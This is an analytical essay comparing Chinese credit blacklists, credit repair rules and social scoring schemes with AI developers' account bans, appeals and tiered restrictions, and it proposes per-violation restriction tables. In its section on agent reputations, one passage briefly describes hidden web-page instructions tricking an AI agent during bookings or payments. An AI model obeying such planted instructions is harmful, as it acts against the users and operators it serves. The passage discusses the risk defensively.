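A court dealing with defaulters starts from a far smaller group of people, who have all already failed to comply with a binding decision. If half of them could pay but refused, a check no better than the AI detector would be right about 99 per cent of the time. The half is invented, but the point holds for any substantial share. Much of the court's advantage comes from looking only at this group, and it would shrink if courts searched the whole population for signs of dishonesty.

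### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table combines this figure with data from an earlier edition (January 2026) of the page it comes from and from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The figures for appeals and reversals in late 2025 come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that collects companies' disclosures.

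| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Anthropic's latest total works out to about 63,000 bans a day. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take more than 650 people working eight hours every day. Software therefore probably decides most bans, while people focus on difficult cases and appeals.

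The reversal rate in the last column can't be read as an error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. A user who has lost months of work has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer may just open another account. Some people with a good case will give up, and reviewers can uphold a ban that was wrong. If the accounts that did not appeal had the same reversal rate as those that did, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. If every ban that was not appealed was correct, there would have been at most 42,000. We can't determine from the published figures where the true number lies between these two, and it could be higher than 1.2 million.

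The share of bans that were appealed barely changed as bans increased, though it should have dropped sharply if the extra bans had fallen only on throwaway accounts whose owners did not care. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Either Anthropic made more mistakes or its reviewers became more willing to reverse bans, and the first explanation seems at least as likely during such a rapid expansion.

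Comparisons with earlier periods need some caution. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which counted 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of that year, mentioned only violations of the usage policy. Later editions also cover the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The headline total does not separate bans for using the service in an unsupported region from bans for dangerous requests.

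OpenAI's threat reports count networks, each of which can contain many accounts. In October 2025 the company said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began public reporting in February 2024. This count cannot be compared with Anthropic's figures because it uses a different unit and does not cover appeals.

### Who is behind the record

A Chinese court must record a listed person's name, sex, age and identity number. For an organisation, it must record the unified social credit code or an older organisation code, and the legal representative's name. Cao (2026) noted in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* that the public online list partly obscures identity numbers, so an employer who searches for a common name may confuse two people. Ticketing systems that check the full number avoid this problem.

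The numbers make it hard for a defaulter to escape a listing by using another name, and the legal representative's name can help link a failed company to its successor. But neither can correct a case that names the wrong person from the start, and a false debt recorded under someone's real identity number will stay attached to them as reliably as a real one would.

Most AI accounts have a much weaker link to a person. An email address, phone number or payment card may belong to someone else, and a reseller can put many customers behind one account. Someone who loses an account for misuse can try to open another under a false identity. Losing an account does more harm to an honest user, who is less likely to have a spare and may depend on the account for work.

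The distillation allegations of 2026 show how hard this makes enforcement. Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

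Many requests made for distillation are harmless on their own. A student could ask the same question about mathematics or programming without breaking any rule. The alleged violation lies in the purpose of the requests and the coordination between accounts, so a developer has to connect the accounts through evidence such as shared network addresses, payment details and similar patterns of requests. Anthropic said it had linked the campaigns to the three companies this way. The evidence may be strong, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot examine its records as a court would.

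Linking accounts also creates a new source of error, because two customers of the same reseller may share a network address and a payment method without knowing each other. If one of them is copying the model, the other may lose access too. The accused company can turn to another developer unless the two developers share information about bans. Developers could require government identity documents for every account, as they already do for some sensitive uses, but then ordinary users would have to provide them just to get help with a letter. A determined company could still pay other people to sign up.

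## How each restriction is tied to a violation, and how long it lasts

Once a Chinese authority has established a violation, it must apply the consequence set out in the basic list of punishments. AI developers also restrict customers who break their rules, but they choose from a few increasingly severe responses. The most severe, closing the account, blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

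### A lookup table of punishments

The National Development and Reform Commission's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）* (2025), the 2025 edition of the basic list, has five columns besides the row number. An official, or a company worried about its own position, can read across a row. The entry for someone who has promoted a product in a false advertisement looks like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Ban from a market or industry |
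| Content | May not endorse advertisements for a set period |
| Target | A person or organisation that received a penalty less than three years ago for recommending or vouching for something in a false advertisement |
| Legal basis | Advertising Law, Article 38 |
| Enforcing body | Market regulator |

According to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026), the edition that replaced this one in March 2026 also has 14 measures in three classes and is valid for two years, though individual rows may have changed.

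An explanatory note to the 2025 edition describes the classes. Measures in the first class take away rights or add duties. In the second, public bodies manage their own benefits and inspections, and in the third, private bodies act on their own account, for example when a bank lends more cautiously. The note gives examples for each class but does not assign all 14 measures, so the position of a few in this table is a matter of judgement:

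| Class | Measures |
|---|---|
| Reducing rights or adding duties | Bans from a market or industry; bans from an occupation; limits on holding senior posts; limits on spending; bans on leaving the country; limits on enrolling in or returning to education |
| Managing state benefits and supervision | Limits on state-funded projects; limits on preferential policies and simplified procedures; exclusion from awards; closer supervision; entry on a blacklist; sharing and publishing records; passing records to government departments for reference |
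| Action by private bodies | Passing records to credit agencies, banks and other businesses for reference |

Blacklisting is the hardest measure to classify because formally it only creates a record, but that record then triggers several of the other measures.

Restrictions in the first class reduce someone's rights or add to their duties, and a public body may not go beyond the list to impose them unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document allows it. The note sets no such limit on the second class, apparently on the view that nobody has a right to a subsidy or an award. The distinction may matter little to a company that depends on state-funded projects, since losing them can cost it far more than a fine.

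The rows also vary in precision. Those for market and occupational bans mostly cite a specific article of a law. The rows on blacklists name 41 lists, and many define their targets circularly. For example, the construction blacklist covers businesses with "specified" seriously dishonest conduct in construction, so a company has to find the sector's own rules to learn what that conduct is. Closer supervision can apply to any business with a bad credit record, regardless of what it did.

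A companion catalogue limits what can go into the records. The commission's *关于印发《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》和《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的通知* (2025) allows 13 categories of information, including court judgments, administrative penalties and broken promises to regulators. Public bodies may not add other information to a credit record unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document provides for it. The new list of rewards has a similar layout to the list of punishments. Wei reported that it names the recipient, the certifying department and the provider for each reward.

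### Restrictions that fit the violation

The advertising ban closely matches the violation. An endorser who misused an audience's trust cannot endorse again for three years, but can still act, sing or run a business. The market regulator already handles advertising cases, so no unrelated agency has to interpret the record.

Some restrictions are narrower still, covering only one product or procedure. A manufacturer that loses its licence for a controlled industrial product cannot reapply for that licence for a set period. A seed company that fakes trial data can no longer use a special approval route that the Seed Law gives to companies that breed, produce and sell their own seed. The seed restriction resembles moving an AI customer out of trusted access, because the company loses a procedure that relied on its honesty.

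The row on telecom fraud is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a limit on an AI account. It covers people who illegally sell, rent out or lend phone cards, bank accounts or internet accounts, which fraudsters use to hide their identity. The authorities can limit the functions of these people's cards and accounts, stop transactions away from a bank counter and suspend new services. They may still be able to pay bills at a branch, but they lose the functions that a fraud ring would want.

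A restriction can closely match the violation and still be severe. A ship's captain who flees after an accident at sea can never again apply for a seafarer's certificate, and someone sentenced to prison for a food safety crime is banned for life from managing food production. China Justice Observer (2023) quoted the planning commission as promising not to punish dishonest parties permanently. The lifetime bans do not quite contradict this promise, because they come from individual statutes and credit repair covers only what the law allows to be repaired.

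### Judgment defaulters and joint punishment

The restrictions on a judgment defaulter cover much more of the person's life. The defaulter may not join the civil service or work for a state-owned enterprise or public institution. The defaulter also faces restrictions on setting up a financial company, issuing bonds, trading in hazardous chemicals and taking part in government investment projects. The defaulter may not fly, buy property, go on holiday, stay in a starred hotel or send a child to an expensive private school. The ban also covers every seat on the fastest trains, whose numbers begin with G, and seats in first class or above on other high-speed trains.

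No single agency could enforce all of these restrictions, so the system depends on joint punishment. The court shares its list with other bodies, which check names against it and apply the restrictions in their own fields without examining the debt again. The civil aviation authority handles flights, the state railway company handles trains, and education departments handle school places. The basic list does not grade these restrictions by the size of the debt, so someone who withholds 20,000 yuan can face the same restrictions as someone who withholds 20 million.

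If the defaulter is a company, the spending limits also cover its legal representative, its controller and anyone directly responsible for the failure to pay. Otherwise, the people in charge could leave the company's debts unpaid and spend its money on themselves.

Other blacklists also carry restrictions that reach beyond the area of the violation. An employer listed for not paying migrant workers cannot bid for government procurement or for projects that must go to tender. A business on any of the serious blacklists can lose its honours and its access to state-funded projects.

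Chinese legal scholars have criticised joint punishment on two main grounds. One is the principle against improper connection, which they took from German administrative law. Under this principle, an authority should not burden someone for reasons unrelated to the purpose of its power. An unpaid debt to a supplier, for example, has no bearing on a railway company's duties to keep passengers safe and collect fares. The private-school limit raises a further problem because part of the burden falls on a child who owes nothing.

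The other objection is that the state punishes the same act twice. LexisNexis reported that the market regulator blacklists companies after a relatively severe penalty, so a company may pay a fine and then lose subsidies and contracts for the same violation. China's Administrative Penalty Law forbids authorities to fine someone twice for the same act, but it does not clearly prevent them from adding a different kind of burden to the fine.

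Part of the legal basis for the restrictions on defaulters is also weak. The spending limits rest on the Civil Procedure Law and rules of the Supreme People's Court, but for the bans on entering certain industries, the 2025 table cites only a policy document from the Party and the State Council. That falls short of what the March 2025 guideline requires for taking away someone's rights. China Briefing's *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* adds that, under the guideline, authorities are to match penalties to the severity of the violation.

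Officials defend the restrictions by arguing that a judgment means little if a debtor can ignore it and still live well. Debtors can put flats in relatives' names and move money between companies faster than a court can trace it. Restrictions on flights and hotels work even when the court cannot find the property. Xi Danni reports that, according to the Supreme People's Court, 18.85 million debtors have complied because of this pressure. It is not possible to tell from this total which restrictions made them pay.

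The defence works better for some restrictions than for others. Limits on spending on golf or a new villa and on leaving the country help to collect the debt, even though they do not concern the transaction that created it. The money could have gone to the creditor, and a debtor who goes abroad may be out of the court's reach. The ban on public employment does not help to collect the debt, since the debtor could use a salary to repay it or the court could seize part of that salary. The ban on second-class seats on G trains saves the creditor very little and makes it harder for the debtor to travel for work.

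The objection about double punishment is also weaker when the person can end the restriction. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2017 rules, a court must remove a debtor from the list within three working days of full payment, so a debtor who can pay controls how long the restriction lasts. The objection is stronger for a company on a regulator's blacklist, which may have to wait a year even if it paid its fine and corrected the problem on the first day. It is strongest for a debtor who cannot pay and faces the spending restriction anyway.

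### How long a record lasts

Since 1 April 2026, the planning commission's *信用修复管理办法* (2025), the rules on credit repair, have set the periods for which the Credit China website displays negative records. A regulator can define the grades more exactly for its own sector. Otherwise, the following apply:

| Grade | Typical grounds | Shortest display period | Longest display period |
|---|---|---|---|
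| Minor | A warning, a small fine or entry on a list of businesses with irregular filings | None; normally not displayed | 3 months |
| General | A larger fine or confiscation of illegal property | 3 months | 1 year |
| Serious | A very large fine, a suspended or revoked licence, an order to stop business, a blacklisting or repeated violations | 1 year | 3 years |

The period starts on the date of the official decision. If one violation leads to several kinds of penalty, the longest period applies. Credit China does not normally display records about individuals, but the courts publish the judgment defaulter list separately, under their own time limits. Most grounds for listing carry a two-year term, which a court can extend by one to three years for serious violence or several kinds of misconduct.

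Before a company can have a record removed early, the minimum display period must have passed, and the company must have corrected the violation, carried out every duty the penalty imposed, and publicly promised that its documents are genuine. Other laws and departmental rules can add conditions. The company applies through the Credit China website, which passes the request to the body that made the original finding and should reply to the company within 10 working days. The State Council's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025) had set out this single point of entry the previous June.

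CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* tells companies that records disappear automatically after the longest period, but the measures make an exception for companies that have still not corrected the violation or carried out their duties. The sector regulator's own rules then apply, so the record of a company that simply waits may stay on display for more than three years.

Regulators can also choose periods at the strict end of the range. Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026) reports that the financial regulator set a three-year term for its new blacklist, the longest period for serious records.

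The display period and the restriction can differ in length. After repair, agencies must stop using the record and lift restrictions "according to law". If a statute bars an endorser for three years, repairing the record after one year would presumably leave the ban in place. Someone who checks only Credit China could then wrongly conclude that the ban had ended.

### One company's case

Suppose that on 1 June 2026 a market regulator fines a noodle maker in Chongqing for false labels, and the regulator's rules treat the fine as a larger one. This creates a general record, which Credit China displays. Inspectors may visit more often, other departments may take the record into account, and the company's bank can see it when considering a loan. If the fine is large enough, procurement law also bars the company from government contracts for a time.

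The company pays in June and prints new labels, but it cannot apply until the three-month minimum ends on 1 September. It then uploads proof of payment, evidence of the new labels and a signed commitment. Applying is free. The regulator has three working days to accept the application and another seven to decide. If any documents are missing, the regulator must list them all together, so that it cannot send the company back repeatedly.

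The company should have its answer by 15 September, or about two weeks later if the case is complicated. If the regulator approves the application, Credit China stops displaying and sharing the record. Private credit services that copied the record must update their copies, and the platform can stop supplying them with data if they are slow and the delay harms the company.

If the regulator had also suspended the company's licence, the record would be serious and the company could not apply before 1 June 2027. Lying about a minor matter has much worse consequences than the matter itself. If the company had forged the payment receipt, Credit China would display a new record of that dishonesty for three years, and the company could not repair the original record during that time.

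If the noodle maker instead believes its labels were accurate, repair is of little use, because it is for companies that have corrected a violation. The company would have to challenge the fine itself, and the record would normally stay visible until the review or lawsuit ended. If the website merely showed the wrong amount, the company could file an objection, which the regulator must check within seven working days of accepting it. CMS notes that an objection made through Credit China leads only to a limited check for errors, omissions and outdated entries. A company that wants the authority to reconsider the substance must object to the authority directly, within 30 days for a listing by the market regulator.

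If a court has approved a rescue plan for an insolvent company, the authority must hide the company's record and lift restrictions that would obstruct the plan within 10 working days of an application. If the plan fails, the record reappears. Without this exception, a record meant to protect future customers could prevent the company from earning the money it needs to repay its creditors.

### What a similar table would look like for AI

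An AI developer could write its own table. The example below borrows some periods from the Chinese measures, but the rows are invented. A developer would need experience to set the periods well.

| Violation | Capability withdrawn | Duration | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vetted security tester attacks a system without permission | Attack work on live systems | 1 year | A new review, then written permission for each target |
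| A company lets outsiders use its vetted accounts | The specialised models | 3 months | Named users with security keys |
| An intruder takes over a vetted account | All vetted access, immediately | Until the account is secure | New login details and a check of recent activity |
| A customer collects answers in bulk to train a rival model | High-volume access | 1 year | An audit of how the customer uses answers |
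| An applicant forges identity papers | Every tier that depends on vetting | 3 years | Fresh verification by an outside body |
| A user seeks help to kill many people | The whole account | No fixed end | An appeal showing that the finding was wrong |

The condition for restoring access should address the cause of the problem. If an intruder took over a customer's account, the customer has done nothing dishonest, and a waiting period would only deprive them of tools they use for defence. A tester who attacked someone else's system has shown poor judgement or worse, and changing a password wouldn't show that they can be trusted again.

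A developer would also need the two Chinese columns that this table leaves out, which give the legal basis and the enforcing body. It could replace the legal basis with the published rule that was in force when the customer acted, and the enforcing body with the team that applies the restriction and a different team that hears appeals. These details would prevent a reviewer from removing an unrelated capability just because the customer seemed untrustworthy.

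Hosting a model makes such limits technically possible. Under OpenAI's tiers, for example, moving a security tester from Red to Blue would remove nearly all help with advanced attack work but leave ordinary help with repairs.

The boundary is harder to draw where the same knowledge has many uses. A biologist who has lost access to help with dangerous viruses may ask about harmless ones and apply the answers to the dangerous ones. The developer can widen the restriction, but then the biologist also loses help with vaccines.

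### What developers do now

Developers already use several of these steps. The mildest is refusing a single request, which requires no finding about the user and doesn't affect the rest of the account. Harsher steps include the quota cuts and tier changes in OpenAI's plan and the suspensions and bans that Anthropic uses.

These ladders rank responses mainly by severity, while the Chinese table also ties each response to a subject. Cutting a quota makes sense for a customer who is copying answers in bulk, but it does little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer. Moving a customer down a tier works better when the higher tier unlocked the misused capability. Closing the account is the worst fit for most violations, because a programmer who broke a security rule also loses help with spreadsheets and letters.

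Developers still have reasons to prefer closing accounts. Closure costs little, works at once and does not require staff to decide which capabilities are related. A company that issues millions of bans in six months cannot negotiate a return plan with every spammer. Many of the accounts probably have no honest use to protect, and their owners can open new ones. A detailed table is most worthwhile for vetted customers and paying organisations, because the developer knows who they are and a mistaken closure could stop important work.

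Mistakes in automated detection are another reason to keep restrictions narrow. If a classifier wrongly flags an honest security engineer, losing one capability for a few days does less damage than losing the whole account. When a restriction is small and easy to reverse, the developer can act sooner on weak evidence, then look for stronger evidence before imposing a broader restriction.

The larger gap is in what happens after a restriction is imposed. An appeal helps a user who did not break the rule or who received too harsh a response, while Chinese credit repair also helps a company that broke the rule and has since corrected the problem. A developer that offers only appeals gives a guilty but reformed customer a reason to deny everything or to open another account under a false name. A known date and a clear condition for return would make honesty more attractive, though a determined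 attacker could also wait out the period.

### Where narrow restrictions fail

Per-violation restrictions assume that misconduct in one activity does little to predict what the same person will do in another. This is usually reasonable. A company that shares a login to save money has shown no interest in making weapons. But someone who asks for help releasing a pathogen in a crowded station has shown an intent to harm people, and could pursue it with chemicals or an attack on a hospital's computers instead.

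The comparison of benefit (B) and harm (H) used for opening a capability to the public also works for one user, if p is the chance that this user would misuse the capability. The developer should leave the capability available only if p is below B / (B + H). If the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. Suppose an ordinary customer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing the capability, and a customer who shares a login is ten times as likely to misuse it. The chance for the customer who shares a login is then 0.01 per cent, still well below the limit. For the person planning to release a pathogen, even a guess of 10 per cent would be 100 times the limit.

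The developer should close that person's whole account and consider telling the police, even though the same calculation would allow access to some tools. If misuse of a letter-writing tool could do only five times as much harm as its benefit, for example, the limit would be about 17 per cent, and the person would pass. But ordinary requests can support a dangerous plan. A letter can persuade a supplier to sell equipment, and a travel schedule can show when a station is busiest. Once the developer knows what the requests may be for, it cannot judge each one separately.

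Chinese law makes similar exceptions. People with a record of sexual assault, abuse, trafficking or violent injury may not work for any organisation in close contact with minors. The ban covers school cooks as well as teachers because it is based on the danger to children rather than the job in which the offence took place. In serious cases, a developer could likewise withdraw every capability that would help with the same kind of harm before deciding whether to close the account.

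Such exceptions need a high standard of evidence, because a novelist may write a convincing poisoner and a biosecurity researcher may describe an attack to prevent it. If a single alarming sentence were enough, the exception would gradually replace the table. The developer could suspend access at once, because delay may lead to deaths, but have a person read the full conversation and hear from the user before making the closure permanent.

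Forged papers also justify a broad response, though for a different reason. Every trusted tier relies on the developer knowing who the customer is, so a false identity undermines all of them. Ordinary use is unaffected, because the developer never checked papers for it.

Repeated small violations are harder to handle. The Chinese repair measures treat a company that keeps breaking rules despite penalties as a serious case, even if each violation was modest. A developer could do the same when a customer repeatedly breaks one rule, since each repetition makes it less likely that the violations are accidental. But a developer that adds together a shared login, a late payment and a rude message to its staff is judging the customer's general character rather than responding to a specified violation.

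## What changes when violations are combined into one grade

Since 2010, several Chinese local governments and one large technology company have combined unrelated conduct into a single score. Central authorities later stopped cities from punishing people for low scores and largely kept the company's score out of lending. In March 2026, however, the State Council's General Office announced a general grade for companies, to exist alongside the blacklists and redlists.

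### Points for residents

Suining, a county in the eastern province of Jiangsu, began one of the earliest schemes in January 2010. According to *Trust is good, control is better*, every resident started with 1,000 points, and 29 listed acts changed the total. Theft or a traffic violation cost 50 points, breaking the one-child policy 35, and spreading false information 100. Residents with more than 970 points got an A, and those with fewer than 600 got a D. The county planned to use the grades in decisions about licences, government tenders and welfare. Spreading false information would therefore count twice as much as theft, even in a decision about welfare.

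In March 2010 officials printed residents' names, addresses and scores on the front page of the local newspaper. Critics compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese forces had issued in occupied China. The county then dropped some deductions but kept the scheme, and would not tell reporters exactly what it had changed.

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong Province, had the best-known scheme. According to an article in a hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018), each of its 740,000 adult residents started with 1,000 points. A traffic ticket took away 5 points, while a city award for heroism or exemplary business added 30. Every change required an official document. Residents with the top grades could rent public bicycles without a deposit, pay less for heating and borrow on better terms.

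The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system* counted more than 200 ways to gain or lose points in Rongcheng, including giving blood and attracting investment to the city. Few people its reporter met in the city centre had heard of their score. In one village, the article reported, a woman recorded good deeds with pen and paper. One villager got 2 points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop, and another got 30 for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan.

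Suzhou, a city of 10 million people near Shanghai, scored residents out of 200 in a scheme called Osmanthus Points. Bloomberg's *China Vows Bad Social Credit Scores Won't Hurt People's Rights* (2019) reported that the city used nearly two dozen measures, including marital status, education and social-security payments. At first it also counted volunteer hours and the amount of blood donated. High scorers could borrow library books without a deposit and got discounts on public transport and at tourist sites. The city considered letting taxi drivers see a passenger's score before accepting a trip, and planned to penalise people for playing video games, but did neither.

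In September 2020 Suzhou tried a separate "civility score", which deducted points for bad road manners and added them for volunteering. The police suggested it could serve as a "reference" for future warnings or punishments. After a public outcry, the city ended the trial within three days, as AlgorithmWatch's *Suzhou introduced a new social scoring system, but it was too Orwellian* (2020) reported.

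By then the central government had limited what city scores could do. A senior planning official said in 2019 that cities could use personal scores to offer incentives but not to punish anyone. MERICS found in 2021 that a low scorer in the model cities' voluntary schemes lost only minor rewards. Weihai, the larger city that administers Rongcheng, had left jaywalking, red-light and parking records out of its scheme. The 2025 guideline also bans private information and information unrelated to credit from evaluations of individuals.

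Nanyang, a city in central China, has a scheme of this milder kind. Under Nanyang's official rules, each resident starts with 500 points out of 1,000, and the city adds or subtracts points for conduct in five areas, including public morality and obeying the law. The city may not use a low score to punish residents or deny them basic public services. The score still combines unrelated conduct, but mistakes in it harm residents much less.

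### Sesame Credit

Ant, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit in 2015. Citizen Lab's *Cashless Society, Cached Data* (2017) described it as an opt-in service for users of Alipay, Ant's payment app. Scores ran from 350 to 950. Ant based them on users' purchases, personal details, bill and credit card payments, and number of Alipay friends, but did not explain how it combined these data.

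A high score let people rent bicycles or book hotels without a deposit. Some lenders also used it because they could not consult the central bank's credit records and many of their applicants had no borrowing history. For these applicants, a rough score may have been better than nothing. Ant's data on bills and card payments was obviously relevant to whether they would repay a loan, much more so than the number of friends they had.

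The central bank ended Sesame's independent role in lending in 2018, when it had Sesame and seven other companies move their personal credit rating business into a new shared company, Baihang Credit. The eight got equal stakes and an industry association held 36 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *Launch of Unified Platform Boots Private Firms From Personal Credit Business* (2018). *Sesame (Zhima) Score* (Liu and Xu, 2020) reports that Ant had since announced an end to all use of the score in finance. But Qiantang Credit, a firm Ant backs, had applied for a personal credit licence by June 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Ant Group Likely to Sell Stake in China's First Personal Credit Reporting* (2024).

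### A general grade for companies

The new company grade has more official support than any of these scores. Chinese regulators already rate companies in some fields, but on different scales. CMS notes that the tax authorities use five grades and customs uses three. A plan of 29 March 2026 is meant to bring such ratings together. Backer (2026) reproduced and translated it in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*.

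Under the plan, the National Development and Reform Commission assesses how well each company has obeyed laws and regulations overall. Sector regulators then grade companies in their own fields. They must include the commission's result but can choose its weight. Both kinds of evaluation should normally use four grades, from A to D, and must be repeated at least once a year. A company with a D from the commission cannot get an A from a sector regulator, however good its record in that sector.

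The weight that regulators give to the general result could matter more than the rule about a general D, which does not stop a company from getting a B. The plan does not set a weight, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator gives the general result a weight of 20 per cent, and a pollution fine takes 20 points off a company's general score. The company would then lose 4 points in a sector unrelated to pollution. If it had 62 points there and needed 60 for a B, the fine would push it down to a C.

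A sector grade affects how closely a regulator supervises a company. Regulators also consult it when giving out awards, subsidies and fast-track services. The plan encourages banks to ask for less collateral from companies with high grades, and online platforms to send more customers to trustworthy sellers. It forbids officials to use the grades to set up unlawful barriers to market entry or to reduce public services that companies are legally entitled to.

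The general grade therefore supplements the lists rather than replacing them. A ban on endorsing advertisements still requires a specified violation and a legal basis in the basic list of punishments, and a D grade provides neither. The difference between a poor grade and a formal ban may be small for a company that depends on subsidies and cheap loans, because it could lose both over the grade alone.

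The plan also requires sector regulators, by the end of 2026, to review local company ratings and remove those that do not follow national rules. A company can have its grade recalculated after credit repair, and can file an objection with the department that issued the grade. But if a general D is keeping the company's sector grade down, the sector regulator may be unable to raise that grade until the commission changes the D.

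### What one number cannot do

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer gives every user 100 points and requires 60 to use any of its services. User A loses 45 points for a serious cyber violation but earns 10 for paying promptly. User B has never misused the model but has lost 9 points for each of five late payments.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 100 − 45 + 10 = 65 | 100 − 45 = 55 |
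| Result under the unified score | Passes and keeps everything, including cyber tools | Fails and loses everything |
| Result under separate restrictions | Loses cyber access | Loses credit terms and must pay in advance |

The developer could deduct 60 points for the cyber violation instead of 45. User A would then fail with 50 points, but would also lose access to every harmless service, and User B would be no better off.

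Separate pass marks for each service would not solve the problem either. A's score must be lower than B's for A to lose cyber tools while B keeps them, but higher than B's for B to lose credit terms while A keeps them. No choice of points and pass marks can meet both conditions, so the developer has to keep at least two separate records to give each user the restriction that fits.

A real city has had the same difficulty. SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises a study of a city of a million people, which the researchers call Meritown to conceal its identity. Meritown's 2019 rules listed 389 ways to gain or lose points. A resident lost 50 points for abusing a family member and could earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. During the pandemic, the city offered 100 points for helping with disease control, enough to cancel two deductions for family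 abuse.

In Meritown, 71 of the offences lower a resident's letter grade immediately, so officials seem to have recognised that some acts are too serious to offset. A drunk-driving conviction, for example, takes someone from AAA to B regardless of their points. But immediate downgrades only help if officials choose the right offences for them, and two-thirds of the political offences in this group involved petitioning the local government, which is legal.

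The choice of rewards also favoured city residents, who had access to 48 per cent of the reward opportunities. Rural residents had access to only 6 per cent and faced more of the penalties. Two people who behaved equally well could therefore get different grades because one had fewer ways to earn points.

### When a violation should count elsewhere

The best argument for combining records is that one violation may predict another. A lender has good reason to look at unpaid phone bills, because someone who does not pay one company may not pay another. Liu Xinhai, who studied Sesame Credit at Peking University, doubted that such links extended across all the behaviour it measured. "For one score to resolve everything, this is too big a burden," he said in a December 2018 Financial Times article.

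A developer can adapt the earlier comparison of benefit and harm to check whether the link is strong enough. After a violation in area i, it should also restrict the user in area j when

P(j given i) × H > C.

Here P(j given i) is the chance that a user who committed the first violation will later commit the second, H is the harm the second would do, and C is the loss the restriction would cause, including the honest work it would prevent. If H is 1,000 and C is 10, the restriction is justified only when the chance is above 1 per cent. A 5 per cent chance gives an expected harm of 50, which is enough, but a 0.1 per cent chance gives an expected harm of only 1.

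This assumes that the restriction prevents all of the harm. If half of the banned users would do the same thing with another company's model, the developer should count only half of the expected harm. The 5 per cent case would still justify a restriction, since 25 is more than 10.

The result depends heavily on how the developer defines the first violation. Late payment is probably almost useless for predicting whether someone will attack a computer system. Paying with a stolen card, however, shows that the user is willing to commit fraud and is hiding their identity. A score that counts both as "billing violations" hides this difference, which is the information the developer needs most.

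Combining evidence can also reveal a risk that separate rules would miss. Suppose an ordinary user has a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing a cyber tool, and three warning signs each multiply the odds by five. The signs might be a link to a banned account, a false company name and repeated questions about one bank's login page. A user with one sign has a risk of about 0.5 per cent, below the 1 per cent limit. A user with all three has a risk of about 11 per cent if the signs are independent, but the risk could be much lower if all three signs come from using the same reseller.

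This is a strong reason to combine evidence about one kind of harm, but it does not justify a general grade. The three signs are all evidence about whether the user will misuse a cyber tool. Prompt payment should count in the user's favour only if it makes that misuse less likely. Years of paid invoices might make it slightly less likely, because they show that a real company exists, but they should not offset an attack that has already happened.

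The limit is lower when the response is less burdensome. If a manual review imposes a burden of 1 instead of 10 and would prevent most of the harm, a risk slightly above 0.1 per cent is enough to justify it. This makes China's company grade more reasonable for deciding whom to inspect than who gets a subsidy. An unnecessary inspection wastes a day, but a small company might not survive losing its funding.

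### Scores for AI users and agents

Some recent proposals would give reputations to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, such as booking travel. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, lets an agent's clients publish ratings of its work and label what each rating is about. Other services can combine the ratings as they like. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as open-source software in April 2026, gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000 and sorts agents into five tiers.

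The labels in ERC-8004 let a client look only at ratings for the relevant kind of work. A client who needs an agent to handle payments can ignore praise for how fast it writes summaries. If the ratings are combined into a single score, the client can't separate them this way without seeing the records behind it.

One failure sometimes predicts others better for an agent than for a person. If hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent while it is booking a flight, similar instructions may trick it while it is paying an invoice. Other agents that use the same model and software may also be vulnerable. The extension rule would then support restricting the agent in several areas, and perhaps restricting the others, until the operator fixes the weakness. But if the agent booked the wrong flight because the airline's website was out of date, the failure is no evidence of how it handles invoices.

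An agent's past record can also become irrelevant suddenly, because its operator may replace the model, change its instructions or give it access to a bank account while its name and score stay the same. A useful record would therefore identify the version that received each rating, and a major change would require new tests.

A general trust score for human users could also break the law. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act prohibits social scoring. The ban covers private companies as well as governments, and applies when a score of someone's social behaviour or personal characteristics leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the behaviour. Refusing cyber tools to an individual who attacked a system seems compatible with the ban, but taking away the same person's writing assistant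 because of late payments and rude messages would be much harder to defend.

### Gaming, secrecy and too little data

People can raise a score without becoming more trustworthy. A reporter's Sesame score rose from 588 to 669 in two years, according to Quartz's *I fixed my poor credit score by being a more loyal Alibaba consumer*. The reporter thought spending more through Alipay and playing games in the app had helped. This is one person's guess about a secret formula, but many other users were also trying to work out the formula. Coda Story found online guides that promised to maximise a reader's score in a few easy steps.

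Some people preferred to cheat. The World of Chinese's *Credit Crunch* (2018) described a finance consultancy's investigation, which found operators who claimed that for 400 yuan they could replace the information behind someone's score, such as property certificates, driving licences and employers. It is unclear how often this worked.

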